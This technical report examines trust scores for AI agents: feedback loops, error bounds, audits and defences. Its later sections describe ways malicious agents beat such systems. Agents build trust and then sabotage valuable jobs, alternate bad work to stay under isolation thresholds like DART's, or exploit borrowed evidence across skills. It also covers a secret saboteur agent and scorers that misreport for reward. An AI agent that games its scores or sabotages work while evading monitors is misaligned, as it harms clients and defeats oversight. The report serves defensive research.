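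Requiring proof of interaction removes ratings from accounts that never bought anything, but it doesn't stop an attacker from buying from itself. If the attacker pays its own agent $1 from a second account, the payment is genuine and the dollar comes back, so the proof costs only the transaction fee. Giving more weight to reviewers who have spent more has the same problem. On a marketplace that takes 2% of each payment, an attacker can acquire the weight of a $1,000 customer for $20.

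To deter attackers, a system must make reviewers put down deposits that they can lose if their ratings are false, and a reviewer's weight must grow with its deposit at the right rate. If weight were the square root of the deposit, a single $100 deposit would buy a weight of 10, but a hundred accounts with $1 each would have a combined weight of 100. Making weight proportional to the deposit removes the gain from splitting it across accounts, although it lets the richest reviewers dominate. Whoever judges whether a rating is false must not rely on the same trust scores, or a clique could win its disputes as easily as it won its ratings.

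## Test whether the settled score is true

A settled score can be far from the agent's true quality, as the lenient graders' 0.857 was. Before relying on one, the operator needs to know how large the error can be and what would reduce it. A short derivation shows both. It is original to this report, as are the other calculations without a cited source.

### A limit on the error

Let the recorded pass rate be q + b(s). Here q is the agent's true quality, which we hold fixed for now, and b(s) is the distortion at a score of s, the part of the record that comes from the score or from gaming. Assume that b changes by at most a per unit of score, and that a is below 1. Retraining then settles at one score, s\*, which satisfies

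s\* = q + b(s\*).

The error s\* − q is therefore b(s\*), the distortion at the settled score. This can differ from b(q) by at most a|s\* − q|, so

|s\* − q| ≤ |b(q)| + a|s\* − q|,

and collecting the error on the left gives

|s\* − q| ≤ |b(q)|/(1 − a).

The numerator is the error the graders would add if the score they saw were exactly right. Dividing by 1 − a accounts for the loop compounding that error each week. For the lenient graders, b(q) is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and a is 0.3, so the limit is 0.18/0.7 = 0.257, which is exactly the error.

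The error is smaller than the limit when the distortion falls as the score rises. If graders favoured low-scoring agents by adding 0.3(1 − s), the same agent's score would settle at 0.692. That is 0.092 too high, compared with a limit of 0.171.

Whether the score settles depends only on a, but its error also depends on b(q), so the error can be large even when the loop is weak. If graders add a flat 0.2 for every agent, a is 0 and the score settles after one refit, but it stays 0.2 too high.

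### Audits as an anchor

To reduce the error, the operator needs independent audits, checks of an agent's work whose selection and verdict do not depend on its trust score. Suppose audits make up a share w of the grade and ordinary grading makes up the rest. The recorded result is then

wq + (1 − w)(q + b(s)) = q + (1 − w)b(s).

Audits multiply both the distortion and its slope by 1 − w, so the limit becomes

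|s\* − q| ≤ (1 − w)|b(q)|/(1 − (1 − w)a).

With the lenient graders, the results are as follows.

| Weight on audits (w) | Settled score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.257 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.106 |
| 0.75 | 0.649 | 0.049 |
| 0.9 | 0.619 | 0.019 |

Giving audits half the weight removes more than half of the error, because it also weakens the feedback loop. A weight of 0.1 removes very little of the error.

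The share w is a weight in the score, not a share of tasks. A company could audit 25 of an agent's 100 weekly tasks and still give those audits most of the weight, though this would make the score noisier. If the company scored the agent on the audits alone, chance would typically move the weekly result by about 0.098.

The company can make better use of the same 25 audits by estimating the distortion and subtracting it. Each audited task has two verdicts, one from a grader and one from an auditor. The company averages the grader's verdict minus the auditor's across the audited tasks, then subtracts that average from the pass rate on all 100 tasks. The result equals q on average, however lenient the graders are, though chance moves it by about 0.083.

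The published result closest to the audit formula is about language models trained partly on their own output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that if every round of training includes a fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the model's distribution converges to that of the real data. Each round multiplies the remaining gap between the two distributions by the share of model-made data.

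The equivalent for trust scores is a group of graders who echo the score, passing 70% of the work of an agent with a score of 0.7. Their distortion is s − q, which is zero when the score is right, so even a small weight on audits eventually removes the error. With w = 0.1, the error falls to a tenth of its initial size in 22 weeks. The lenient graders' effect is harder to correct because they would push a correct score upward again.

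Keeping all the old data makes the correction far slower. If each week adds 10 audits and 90 echoed grades to one growing pool, then by Hardt's formula halving the error takes about a thousand times as many weeks as have already passed.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they overrate the agent by c on average, the limit on the error becomes

((1 − w)|b(q)| + w|c|)/(1 − (1 − w)a).

With w = 0.5 and c = 0.04, the lenient graders' error would be 0.129 instead of 0.106. An LLM auditor built on the same model as the graders may well miss the same errors they do. If so, c could be large, and more audits by the same model would not help.

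### When the agent's quality responds to the score

So far q has been fixed, but an agent's maker may improve it in response to the score. Let quality change by at most g per unit of score and distortion by at most d. The loop strength is then at most g + d, and the score settles if this is below 1. If q₀ is the quality at which the agent would settle with no distortion, the difference between its settled score and its settled quality is at most

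|b(q₀)| × (1 − g)/(1 − g − d).

Without distortion this limit is zero, so improvement alone causes no error, however strong it is. With a flat distortion, d is 0 and the error equals the size of the distortion, whatever g is.

Improving an agent can indirectly enlarge the error if the distortion grows with the score, because better work raises the score and a higher score makes gaming more rewarding. This is why the maker who both improved its agent and gamed the record had a larger final error (0.171) than the maker who only gamed it (0.15). The operator would probably still prefer the first maker, whose agent does better work.

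Quality can also fall in response to the score, so the score can be accurate even though the agent has become worse. Suppose a maker runs its agent on an expensive model while the agent is unproven, then moves more of the work to a cheap model as the score rises, so that quality at score s is 0.9 − 0.3s. With honest graders, the score settles at 0.692. Auditors would confirm that figure, although the agent's quality was 0.9 when its score was zero.

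### A wrong score with the right ranking

Many systems use trust scores only to rank agents, and a ranking can be right even when every score is wrong. Hardt studies outcomes that equal a stable signal, such as an item's intrinsic quality, plus β times the current prediction. If β is the same for every item, the settled predictions are the stable signal multiplied by 1/(1 − β), which preserves the order when β is below 1. With the lenient graders, for example, agents with true qualities of 0.3 and 0.6 settle at scores of 0.429 and 0.857, so their order is still correct.

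Hardt also analyzes stronger feedback, rescaling all the predictions after each refit to keep their overall size fixed. If the feedback is positive and equally strong for every item, the predictions' proportions approach those of the stable signal, however large β is. When the prediction has nine times as much influence as quality, a measure of the remaining misalignment shrinks by at least 10% per round.

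The ranking in a trust system can fail to match true quality for two reasons. First, scores cannot rise above 1, so under the lenient graders every agent with a true quality of 0.7 or more settles at exactly 1, and the score no longer distinguishes good agents from excellent ones. Second, the feedback may differ between agents. If graders add 0.3s for an agent from a famous company and 0.1s for one from an unknown company, the first agent settles at 0.857 with q = 0.6, while the second settles at only 0.722 with q = 0.65. Hardt's formulas for varying feedback also give each item its own multiplier, so the order can change.

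Hardt uses the ratio of successive changes, as in the earlier ratio test, to recover both β and the stable signal under the constant-feedback model. For the lenient graders, removing the feedback leaves 0.6, which happens to be the agent's true quality.

This method cannot replace an audit, though, because it recovers the pass rate at a score of zero. If the graders also added a flat 0.1 for everyone, the method would return 0.7. If the feedback came from a maker who really improved the agent, the agent's quality would settle at 0.857 and the method would still return 0.6.

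### Stable, optimal and true

Neither the stable point nor the performative optimum has to match the truth. The biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows this. Suppose the coin's built-in bias toward heads is μ = 0.2, so it lands heads 70% of the time without feedback. A forecast of bias θ raises the real bias by εθ, where ε = 0.1.

| | Forecast bias | Bias in the resulting data | Average squared loss |
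|---|---|---|---|
| No-feedback answer | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.2020 |
| Stable point | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.2006 |
| Performative optimum | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.2000 |

If the forecast changes the coin itself, the stable forecast is accurate. If it only changes how someone records the tosses, the coin's bias is still 0.2 and the no-feedback answer is right, although it has the highest loss of the three. The optimum is wrong in both cases. It has the lowest loss because it makes the recorded tosses more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, even though it misses the resulting data by 0.025.

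Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points cannot be too far apart. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, then

‖θ(PO) − θ(PS)‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, let r be the distance between the two points. On the stable point's data, the optimum's loss is at least γr²/2 higher than the stable point's, by strong convexity. But the optimum's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable point's loss on the stable point's data. Switching between the two datasets changes the optimum's loss by at most Lεr, so γr²/2 ≤ Lεr, and therefore r ≤ 2Lε/γ.

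For the lenient graders, changing a fail to a pass changes the squared loss by at most 1, so L = 1. With γ = 2 and ε = 0.3, the theorem implies that the two points are at most 0.3 apart. They are actually 0.143 apart, at 0.857 and 1. The theorem doesn't limit how far either point can be from the true value of 0.6, and both are well above it.

Closeness does not guarantee that a stable point is any good even as a prediction. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give a family of examples in which it is the worst possible choice. The outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Averaged over the data that θ itself produces, the loss is

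(γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The only stable point is 0. If the loop strength ρ = εβ/γ is above 1/2, the bracket is negative, so 0 has the highest loss. Retraining still converges to 0 whenever ρ is below 1. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.7, for example, each refit multiplies θ by 0.7 and moves the model closer to the one with the highest loss. The loss in this case is half the squared error minus half of z², so producing large outcomes lowers a model's loss, but retraining ignores this effect.

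A stricter check would test whether the scores match the grades within every group of agents and at every score level, a property called multicalibration. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently find multicalibrated predictions for many kinds of groups, however the outcomes respond to the predictions. The result covers predictions that influence outcomes without changing the features of the people or things they describe. Perdomo also proves that perfectly calibrated predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible loss.

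If a company assigns 0.5 to every agent, the graders who echo the score pass half of each agent's work. The scores are then calibrated for every group of agents, however small, but they don't distinguish a good agent from a useless one. The squared loss is 0.25, the highest that any score could have with these graders.

Stability is also weak evidence that the score is true, because the no-regret methods Farina and Perdomo studied lead to a stable mixture whether the grades measure quality or nothing.

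### Accurate forecasts that make everyone worse off

In some systems the forecast changes what agents do, so several forecasts could each come true. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a collective-risk game. Each agent in a group decides whether to pay to cooperate. Everyone keeps their money if enough agents cooperate, and risks losing it otherwise. A forecaster publishes a prediction of who will cooperate, and the agents use it to decide.

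If an agent believes the forecast, it cooperates only when its own contribution would make the difference. Take a group of 20 agents that needs 10 cooperators to succeed. If the forecast predicts 15 cooperators, every agent concludes that enough others will contribute, and nobody does. The forecaster retrains on this result and predicts no cooperators. Every agent now concludes that the group will fail even if it contributes, so nobody cooperates, and the forecast is perfectly accurate from then on.

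In this example, only a first forecast of exactly 10 cooperators leads to lasting success, because the 10 agents it names see that they are all needed and the other 10 see that they aren't. A forecast of 9 leads the 11 agents it did not name to cooperate. The next forecast is then 11, which makes everyone stop cooperating.

Góis and colleagues prove the general result for one group whose members fully trust the forecast and whose threshold is at least two cooperators. If the first forecast is random, retraining settles on no cooperation within two steps, except with a probability of order 1/N for N agents, which shrinks toward 0 as the group grows. The forecasts of 10 and 0 are both accurate, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that helps the group.

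They also simulated 20 agents on a network, whose trust in the forecaster rose and fell with its past accuracy. A neural network trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the threshold for success was very low. One trained for the group's success led to more cooperation, but its forecasts were less accurate. They propose training on both goals and letting the designer choose how to balance them.

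This remedy needs a known model of how agents decide, because training calculates how each forecast would change their choices. The operator of an open marketplace has no such model. Góis and colleagues also reject deliberately false forecasts as unethical, but an operator can still choose between settled scores that are equally accurate. For example, if agents do better work when trusted, starting them with a high score may lead to a settled score that is both accurate and better for clients.

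### When the scorer has something to gain

The party that produces the score may also have its own interests. A company might buy trust scores from an outside service and pay it for accuracy, using a scoring rule that would reward honesty if predictions didn't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that such payments generally stop rewarding honesty when they do. The prediction that earns the service the most is usually not a fixed point, because the service can earn more by making the outcome easier to predict.

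They prove limits on how far the best-paid prediction can be from the resulting probabilities and from the fixed point. For a pass-or-fail outcome, squared-error payment and a response slope of 0.3, these limits are 0.15 and 0.21. The second limit contains the same factor, 1/(1 − slope), as the limit on the settled error. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random responses, the average distance between the best-paid prediction and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

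When an outcome has only two possible values, some scoring rules can make the highest-scoring prediction as close to honest as the buyer wants. These rules penalize mistakes in some parts of the scale far more than the same mistakes elsewhere. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring prediction arbitrarily close to honest.

Plain retraining avoids the problem because it picks the score that best fits data already collected, and changing future data doesn't improve that fit. But an operator can accidentally bring the incentive back by testing several scoring models on live traffic and keeping the one with the lowest loss. With the lenient graders, the operator would select the model that steers the most, which gives the agent a score of 1.

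A buyer could instead ask for conditional predictions, such as how likely each agent is to succeed if it gets the task. But this gives a scorer rewarded for accuracy a new reason to misreport. If agent A succeeds 60% of the time and agent B 20%, B's results are easier to predict, so the scorer can claim that A succeeds only 10% of the time to make the router pick B.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes this temptation by making scorers compete. Each scorer receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. If B gets the task, its results are easier for every scorer to predict, so the benefit cancels out. The router takes the most favourable prediction for each agent and picks the agent with the best one. If one scorer understates A's prospects, an honest rival can still report 0.6, so A gets the task and the dishonest scorer receives a lower reward.

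Hudson proves that in equilibrium the buyer always identifies the option it prefers. The proof assumes at least two predictors that all know the true probabilities. The payments strictly reward honesty only about the option chosen. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained in competition became more accurate about all the actions, and the buyer's results kept improving. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the buyer's results levelled off early.

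Competition makes scorers predict the recorded outcome honestly, but that outcome may differ from the truth. If graders are lenient, the scorer that best predicts their leniency wins. If graders also see the prediction, it can change the grade after the router has made its choice. Asking for conditional predictions then no longer removes the feedback.

The operator itself may mislead the agents it scores. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies institutions that publish one model and use another to make decisions. People respond to the published model, so the institution can choose that model for its effect on their behaviour, then fit the hidden model to the resulting data. The paper proves that this can give the institution a lower loss than any single model.

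With the lenient graders, the operator can also reduce the loss by showing one score and predicting the grades with another. If the operator shows them a score of 1, they pass 90% of the agent's work. Predicting their grades with a hidden score of 0.9 then gives an average squared loss of 0.090, compared with 0.100 for the best score that the operator both shows and uses.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also let the institution take into account the harm its deception does to users, as it might to protect its reputation, and found that this did not protect users enough. They call for regulation that holds institutions accountable. An outside auditor of a trust system should therefore confirm that the router uses the same scores that graders and makers see, and should choose which tasks to audit without the operator's help.

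### An acceptance test

An operator can combine these checks into a test that a score must pass before anyone relies on it. The operator first sets a tolerance, the largest error that would not lead to bad decisions.

The operator then restarts the score from different values. This is easier for AI agents than for people, because the operator of an in-house system can register two copies of the same agent under new names, one with a score of 0.1 and one with 0.9. Both copies need enough tasks for their scores to move. No outside maker stands to gain from the copies, so the test can't show whether makers would game the score or improve their agents. The operator should therefore also audit real agents.

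Once the scores settle, the operator draws a random sample of each agent's tasks for audit and removes the agent's name, score and earlier grades. The operator then needs to correct the results for task mix, as in the random-shift test. Otherwise, an agent that got mostly easy tasks could pass with a score that is too high.

Small samples make this test too easy to pass. With 25 audits of an agent whose true quality is 0.6, a score that is 0.15 too high would show no statistically significant error about two times in three. A safer rule is to accept the score only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the error lies within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a perfectly accurate score needs about 250 audits to have an 80% chance of passing.

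Comparing the grader's verdict with the auditor's on each audited task takes far fewer audits if the graders are good. If graders and auditors disagree on 5% of tasks, equally often in each direction, about 50 audits are enough. Pooling audits across twenty agents would reduce the number needed for each agent, but could hide that graders are lenient toward some agents and harsh toward others.

| Scores after the restarts | Audited and recorded quality | Meaning | Next step |
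|---|---|---|---|
| Still moving | Too early to compare | The loop is slow or has no fixed point that retraining can reach | Change the update rule or weaken the loop |
| Same | Agree | The score is accurate for the agents and tasks tested | Accept it |
| Same | Differ | There is one settled score and it is wrong, as with the lenient graders | Remove the distortion, or give audits more weight |
| Different | Agree for both copies | Being trusted changes how well the agent works | Choose the starting score that leads to better work |
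| Different | Differ for at least one copy | The starting score decides how much distortion builds up, as when a voting majority keeps confirming itself | Do not use the score until the loop is weaker |

Agreement at the settled scores does not show what happens at other scores. The random-shift test can explore those scores if auditors check the same tasks. The operator also needs some audits from before the score came into use. Without them, the agent whose maker switched to a cheap model would pass with a score of 0.692, and nobody would know that its quality had once been 0.9.

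## Test the system under attack and watch it in service

The acceptance test shows whether a score is accurate while agents keep behaving as they did during the test. An agent can pass it and start sabotaging its work the following week, so the operator also needs to know how well the system withstands attacks and how to detect problems in service. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

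### Agents that earn trust and then abuse it

Suppose an agent passes its first 100 tasks and fails every task after that. Its Beta score peaks at 0.99 and takes 43 failures to drop below 0.7. A moving average with a step of 0.1 takes four. But the moving average also reacts to bad luck, so an honest agent with a true quality of 0.8 would spend roughly a seventh of its time below 0.7.

A patient attacker can get around the faster rule too. If it works well until the moving average reaches 0.9, then badly until the average falls below 0.7, it settles into a cycle of twelve good results followed by three bad ones. Its success rate is 80%, the same as the honest agent's, so its average score looks normal. Only the timing of its failures is unusual. If a high score brings larger jobs, the attacker fails on some of the largest.

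### Judging the answer as well as the agent

One defence is to check each new piece of work, however good the agent's record is. Zhang and colleagues built MiniRep to do this in multi-agent debate. In these debates, several agents answer the same question and may revise their answers after reading the others, and then a rule combines the answers into one. If the rule relies only on past records, three trusted attackers can outvote seven honest agents.

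MiniRep first estimates the quality of each answer. It looks at how far the other answers agree, counting all agents that run on the same model as one source, and asks a small language model whether the answer seems correct. Another small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. For an answer that raises no alarm, the agent's weight is

record × exp(3(quality − median quality) − 8 × risk),

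where the risk comes from this answer and from past suspicious behaviour. At zero risk, an answer whose quality is 0.3 below the median keeps 41% of the weight its agent's record would give it. A flagged answer keeps almost none.

MiniRep updates the records after the group has answered. One part of the record moves 30% of the way toward a worse result but 8% of the way toward a better one. With pass-or-fail marks, this value would average about 0.52 for an agent that is right 80% of the time, so it is useful for detecting a drop in performance but not for estimating true quality.

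If m agents run on the same model, their combined weight can be at most 1 + 0.15(√m − 1) times the largest weight among them, so three copies with equal weight count as 1.11 agents. In the earlier voting example, three copies of a weak model outvoted two better agents, but under this limit they would lose by 1.11 to 2. To apply this limit, the operator has to know which model each agent runs on, and on an open marketplace they may have to rely on what the agent's maker reports.

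### MiniRep under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, with seven attacks. In three attacks, the malicious agents coordinated on a wrong answer. In two, they behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking. In the other two, they slipped a small error into honest work. Each attack was run with four mixes of strong and weak models and four choices of malicious agents, which gave 112 conditions for each dataset, with 100 tasks in each condition. The seven rival methods included majority voting, Beta reputation and a version of EigenTrust.

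The table shows average scores in percent. MATH contains competition problems, HumanEval Pro tests programming, and GoEmotions asks which emotions a text expresses.

| Task | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, attacked | Best rival, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 66.75 | 59.25 | 61.95 | 54.37 |
| HumanEval Pro | 77.75 | 79.50 | 78.15 | 77.92 |
| GoEmotions, exact answers | 21.75 | 21.50 | 21.16 | 19.59 |
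| GoEmotions, partial credit | 34.42 | 36.42 | 33.94 | 34.87 |

On MATH, MiniRep beat every rival in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. Its advantage disappeared when all ten agents used weak models: it averaged 35.7%, and Beta reputation averaged 36.0%. On the other tasks it was sometimes slightly ahead and sometimes behind.

Beta reputation lost 0.88 points to the attacks on MATH, compared with 4.80 for MiniRep. MiniRep's lead over Beta shrank from 11.5 points without attacks to 7.6 with them, so its advantage on MATH comes mainly from choosing better answers. Its rivals couldn't judge the current answer before voting. No test removed MiniRep's answer checks while keeping the rest of the system, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from reputation.

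Reputation helped against agents that built up trust before attacking. In one mix of models on HumanEval Pro, majority voting's score fell from 83% to 45–48% when these agents attacked on every task, while MiniRep scored 81–82% and the best competing method 78–81%. MiniRep scored this well even though its detector flagged only about 10% of malicious answers on HumanEval Pro. On MATH, it flagged about 35%.

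These tests barely exercise the feedback loop. Every agent answers every question, and MiniRep's quality estimates don't depend on reputation, so a high reputation score can't raise an honest agent's quality estimates. Zhang and colleagues also replayed stored answers without debate rounds.

### Trust that spreads from one skill to another

A router has to choose an agent before the work is done, so it can't compare finished answers. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* tests when a router does better with a separate score for each skill than with a single score, and what happens when each score also uses evidence from related skills.

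The study measures routing regret, the gap in true ability between the best agent for a skill and the one the router chooses. In simulations with twelve agents and four skills, borrowing helped when agents differed widely, evidence was sparse and skills were correlated. With one result per agent and skill, borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. It made little difference when evidence was plentiful, and a single score was good enough when agents were similar.

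The gain on real data was modest. The study used published results from 14 agents, built on models from 2023 and 2024, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, such as payments and phone calls. Sending each task to the best agent for that app succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for sending every task to the best agent overall. Some of this gain may be luck, because the study chose and scored the best agents on the same results. The gain nearly vanished on a harder set of tasks.

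Borrowing also lets an agent earn trust on an easy skill and spend it on another. With two skills, the score on the target skill is

(n₁o₁ + βn₂o₂)/(n₁ + βn₂),

where n₁ and o₁ are the agent's number of tasks and success rate on the target skill, n₂ and o₂ are the same for the related skill, and β is the strength of borrowing. If the agent has never tried the target skill, n₁ is 0. Then β and n₂ cancel, and the score is simply o₂. One perfect result on the easy skill gives a score of 1 on the target skill, higher than that of any experienced agent with a few failures.

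In a test on the AppWorld data, the attacker had a perfect record on note-taking and no ability at phone tasks. The router sent it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The attacker's record was genuine, so better grading would not have helped. Limiting how many easy tasks count, or reducing β to any value above 0, does not change the formula's answer. Borrowing only between skills that are correlated among honest agents also failed, because these two skills had a correlation of 0.86.

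The study's remedy is a gate that lets an agent borrow evidence only after at least one direct result on the target skill. The gate brought the regret back to 0, but it isn't a complete defence. An attacker that had failed one phone task could still take over with 64 perfect note-taking results. After two failures, 64 such results were not enough.

The gate also doesn't stop an incompetent agent that gets lucky on its only phone task, because that agent scores 1 with or without borrowing. A Beta score on the target skill would help, because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the agent's record. With β = 0.1, an agent with 24 perfect note-taking results and no phone tasks would then score 3.4/4.4, or 0.77, even without the gate. Under the gate, honest newcomers get no credit for related skills, so they need another way to get a first task, such as the router's random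 share.

### How quickly to isolate an agent

Some systems remove agents that seem malicious. DART, for example, gives each task an anomaly score between 0 and 1, based on factors including failure, poor quality and lateness. It permanently isolates an agent whose average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. Kumal and colleagues tested this by adding three malicious agents to 19 honest ones and running the system for 150 rounds. From round 30, the three malicious agents spoiled 100%, 70% and 60% of their work.

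DART isolated the three attacking agents in rounds 32, 41 and 50, and did not isolate any honest agents. The success rate was 100% before the attack, 87.6% in rounds 30 to 64, and 99.8% after that. The agent that spoiled everything still had the starting reputation of 0.50 when it began doing so, so it had no earned trust to abuse. The result shows how quickly DART removes an obviously bad agent, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle one with a long good record.

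Faster isolation brings more mistakes. In a separate simulation, lowering the limit to 0.35 cut the average delay to 7.3 rounds, but DART then isolated 13.2% of honest agents. Isolation is permanent, so DART can't correct these mistakes. At limits of 0.55 and above, it isolated no honest agents, with delays of up to 15.7 rounds. Averaging over 20 tasks instead of three lengthened the delay from 6.1 to 48 rounds.

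An agent can also do harm while keeping its average anomaly score below the limit. If it spoils every second task, it spoils at most three in any five. Even if each spoiled task got the maximum anomaly score of 1, the average over those five would be only slightly above 0.6, so DART would never isolate the agent. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who know the threshold.

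*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges messages between agents using a language model's attention patterns, which show how strongly the model focuses on each part of the text. The system removes an agent when it flags more than 80% of the agent's messages over the last 20 queries. In tests with four kinds of attack, it removed every attacker and no honest agents. But it flags roughly 85% of malicious messages and 8% of ordinary ones, so if an agent alternated between the two, the system would flag fewer than half of its messages, which is below the 80% threshold for removal.

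### Good scores and bad decisions

An accurate score helps little if agents don't know how to use it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five LLM agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, and one had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the four honest agents could pass one without the saboteur, and every negotiation had at least one deal that all four could accept.

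The honest agents soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth negotiation in the harder setting, where two of the honest agents bargained hard, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But scores alone did not significantly raise the share of negotiations that ended in agreement. An honest agent often held out for better terms, and its vote and the saboteur's were together enough to block the deal. Some agents took the saboteur's expected refusal as proof that the deal had already failed.

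Telling the agents how to use the scores sometimes helped a lot. In the easier setting, with one hard bargainer, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations without trust scores and 68.5% with scores and instructions. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most 16 percentage points in that setting, and none of their changes in the harder setting was significant.

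Two further tests help explain the gain. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, the instructions made no significant difference. When they gave Grok agents the scores from the runs without instructions and added the instructions, agreement in the easier setting rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The original scores were therefore good enough, but the agents had failed to use them.

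One of the scoring methods has its own feedback loop. It counts how often others accept an agent's proposals, and agents accept proposals more readily from those they trust. When Gemini agents used this method, most of their votes on distrusted proposers were about honest agents who bargained hard, not the saboteur. The study did not measure how much of that distrust came from earlier distrust.

### Let the attackers adapt

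Most of these tests fix the attack in advance. DART's malicious agents spoil a set share of their work, and the saboteur's instructions never change. In MiniRep's adaptive attack, the current reputations determine which malicious agents act, but the same plan runs against every rival method. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers choose when to cheat, but bad ratings do not reduce their sales. None of these designs shows where scores settle when attackers study each new score, change their behaviour, and thereby change the data for the next refit.

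An experiment could test this using programming tasks with two sets of tests. The graders see one set, while a hidden set measures true quality and never affects the scores. Each week the system refits the scores, and the router and graders use the new ones. Each maker then sees its agent's score and income, and looks for a more profitable strategy within a fixed budget. It can improve the agent, please the graders, sabotage valuable jobs, switch to a cheaper model or start again under a new name.

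The researchers would run three versions of this market:

- attackers adapt and the system retrains its scores
- attackers adapt but the scores stay frozen
- attackers follow a fixed plan and the system retrains its scores

Comparing the first version with the second shows the effect of retraining, and comparing the first with the third shows the effect of adaptation. Each version should include runs with low and high starting scores. Agents in one market affect one another, so each run counts as a single observation. If the final error in the scores typically varies by 0.05 between runs, about 16 runs of each version are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 between versions.

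The main result would be the gap between the settled scores and the hidden test results. The researchers should also record the attackers' profits and whether the scores settle, since attackers may keep rebuilding trust and abusing it. Repeating the experiment and giving the attackers larger budgets would show whether the system is robust or the attackers ran out of money.

### What to watch in service

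No test covers every attack, so the operator should keep watching the system. Counting the agents that received work doesn't show whether one of them received most of it. A better measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of work. It equals 20 when twenty agents share the work equally, but only about 1.5 when one agent gets 81% and the other 19 get 1% each.

To look for failures after trust peaks, the operator should start counting tasks when the score passes a fixed level, such as 0.9. If the count starts at the highest point of a moving average instead, a failure follows by definition. The operator should compare the failure rate after the score passes that level with the agent's long-run rate, not with the rate just before, because unusually few failures occur while a score is rising to a high level.

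Three weekly checks on each of twenty agents produce about three false alarms a week if each check has a 5% false-alarm rate. Waiting for the same alarm two weeks running reduces this to about one every seven weeks, if chance variation is independent from week to week. When the alarm is real, waiting allows an extra week of damage, which the operator can limit by capping the value of the agent's jobs after the first alarm.

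| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alternate between high and low | Steep negative feedback, or a cut-off that changes an agent's work | Compare task difficulty in high-score and low-score weeks | Move scores only part of the way at each update, or replace the cut-off with a gradual change |
| Scores harden while audit results drift | Old results outweigh new ones, or graders follow the score | Compare the score with recent blind audits alone | Discount old results, hide scores from graders, and reassess an agent after a model change |
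| The variety of agents in use falls | The router keeps choosing early leaders | Try neglected agents on random tasks | Give more tasks out at random |
| Ratings come mainly from a group whose members rate one another | A clique or Sybil identities | Recompute scores without the group, and look for shared owners or funding, as in the ERC-8004 study | Cap the group's total weight and audit its members' work |
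| Failures rise just after trust peaks | The agent is abusing earned trust, or trusted agents get harder tasks | Compare with the agent's long-run failure rate on the same type of task | Check work on valuable jobs whatever the score, and raise job limits slowly |
| An agent has a high score on a skill it has hardly used | The score borrows evidence from another skill | Recompute it from direct results only | Require several direct tests before important work |
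| Scores identify bad agents but results do not improve | Agents or staff don't act on the scores | Compare decisions made with real and random scores on practice tasks | Give clear rules for using the scores |
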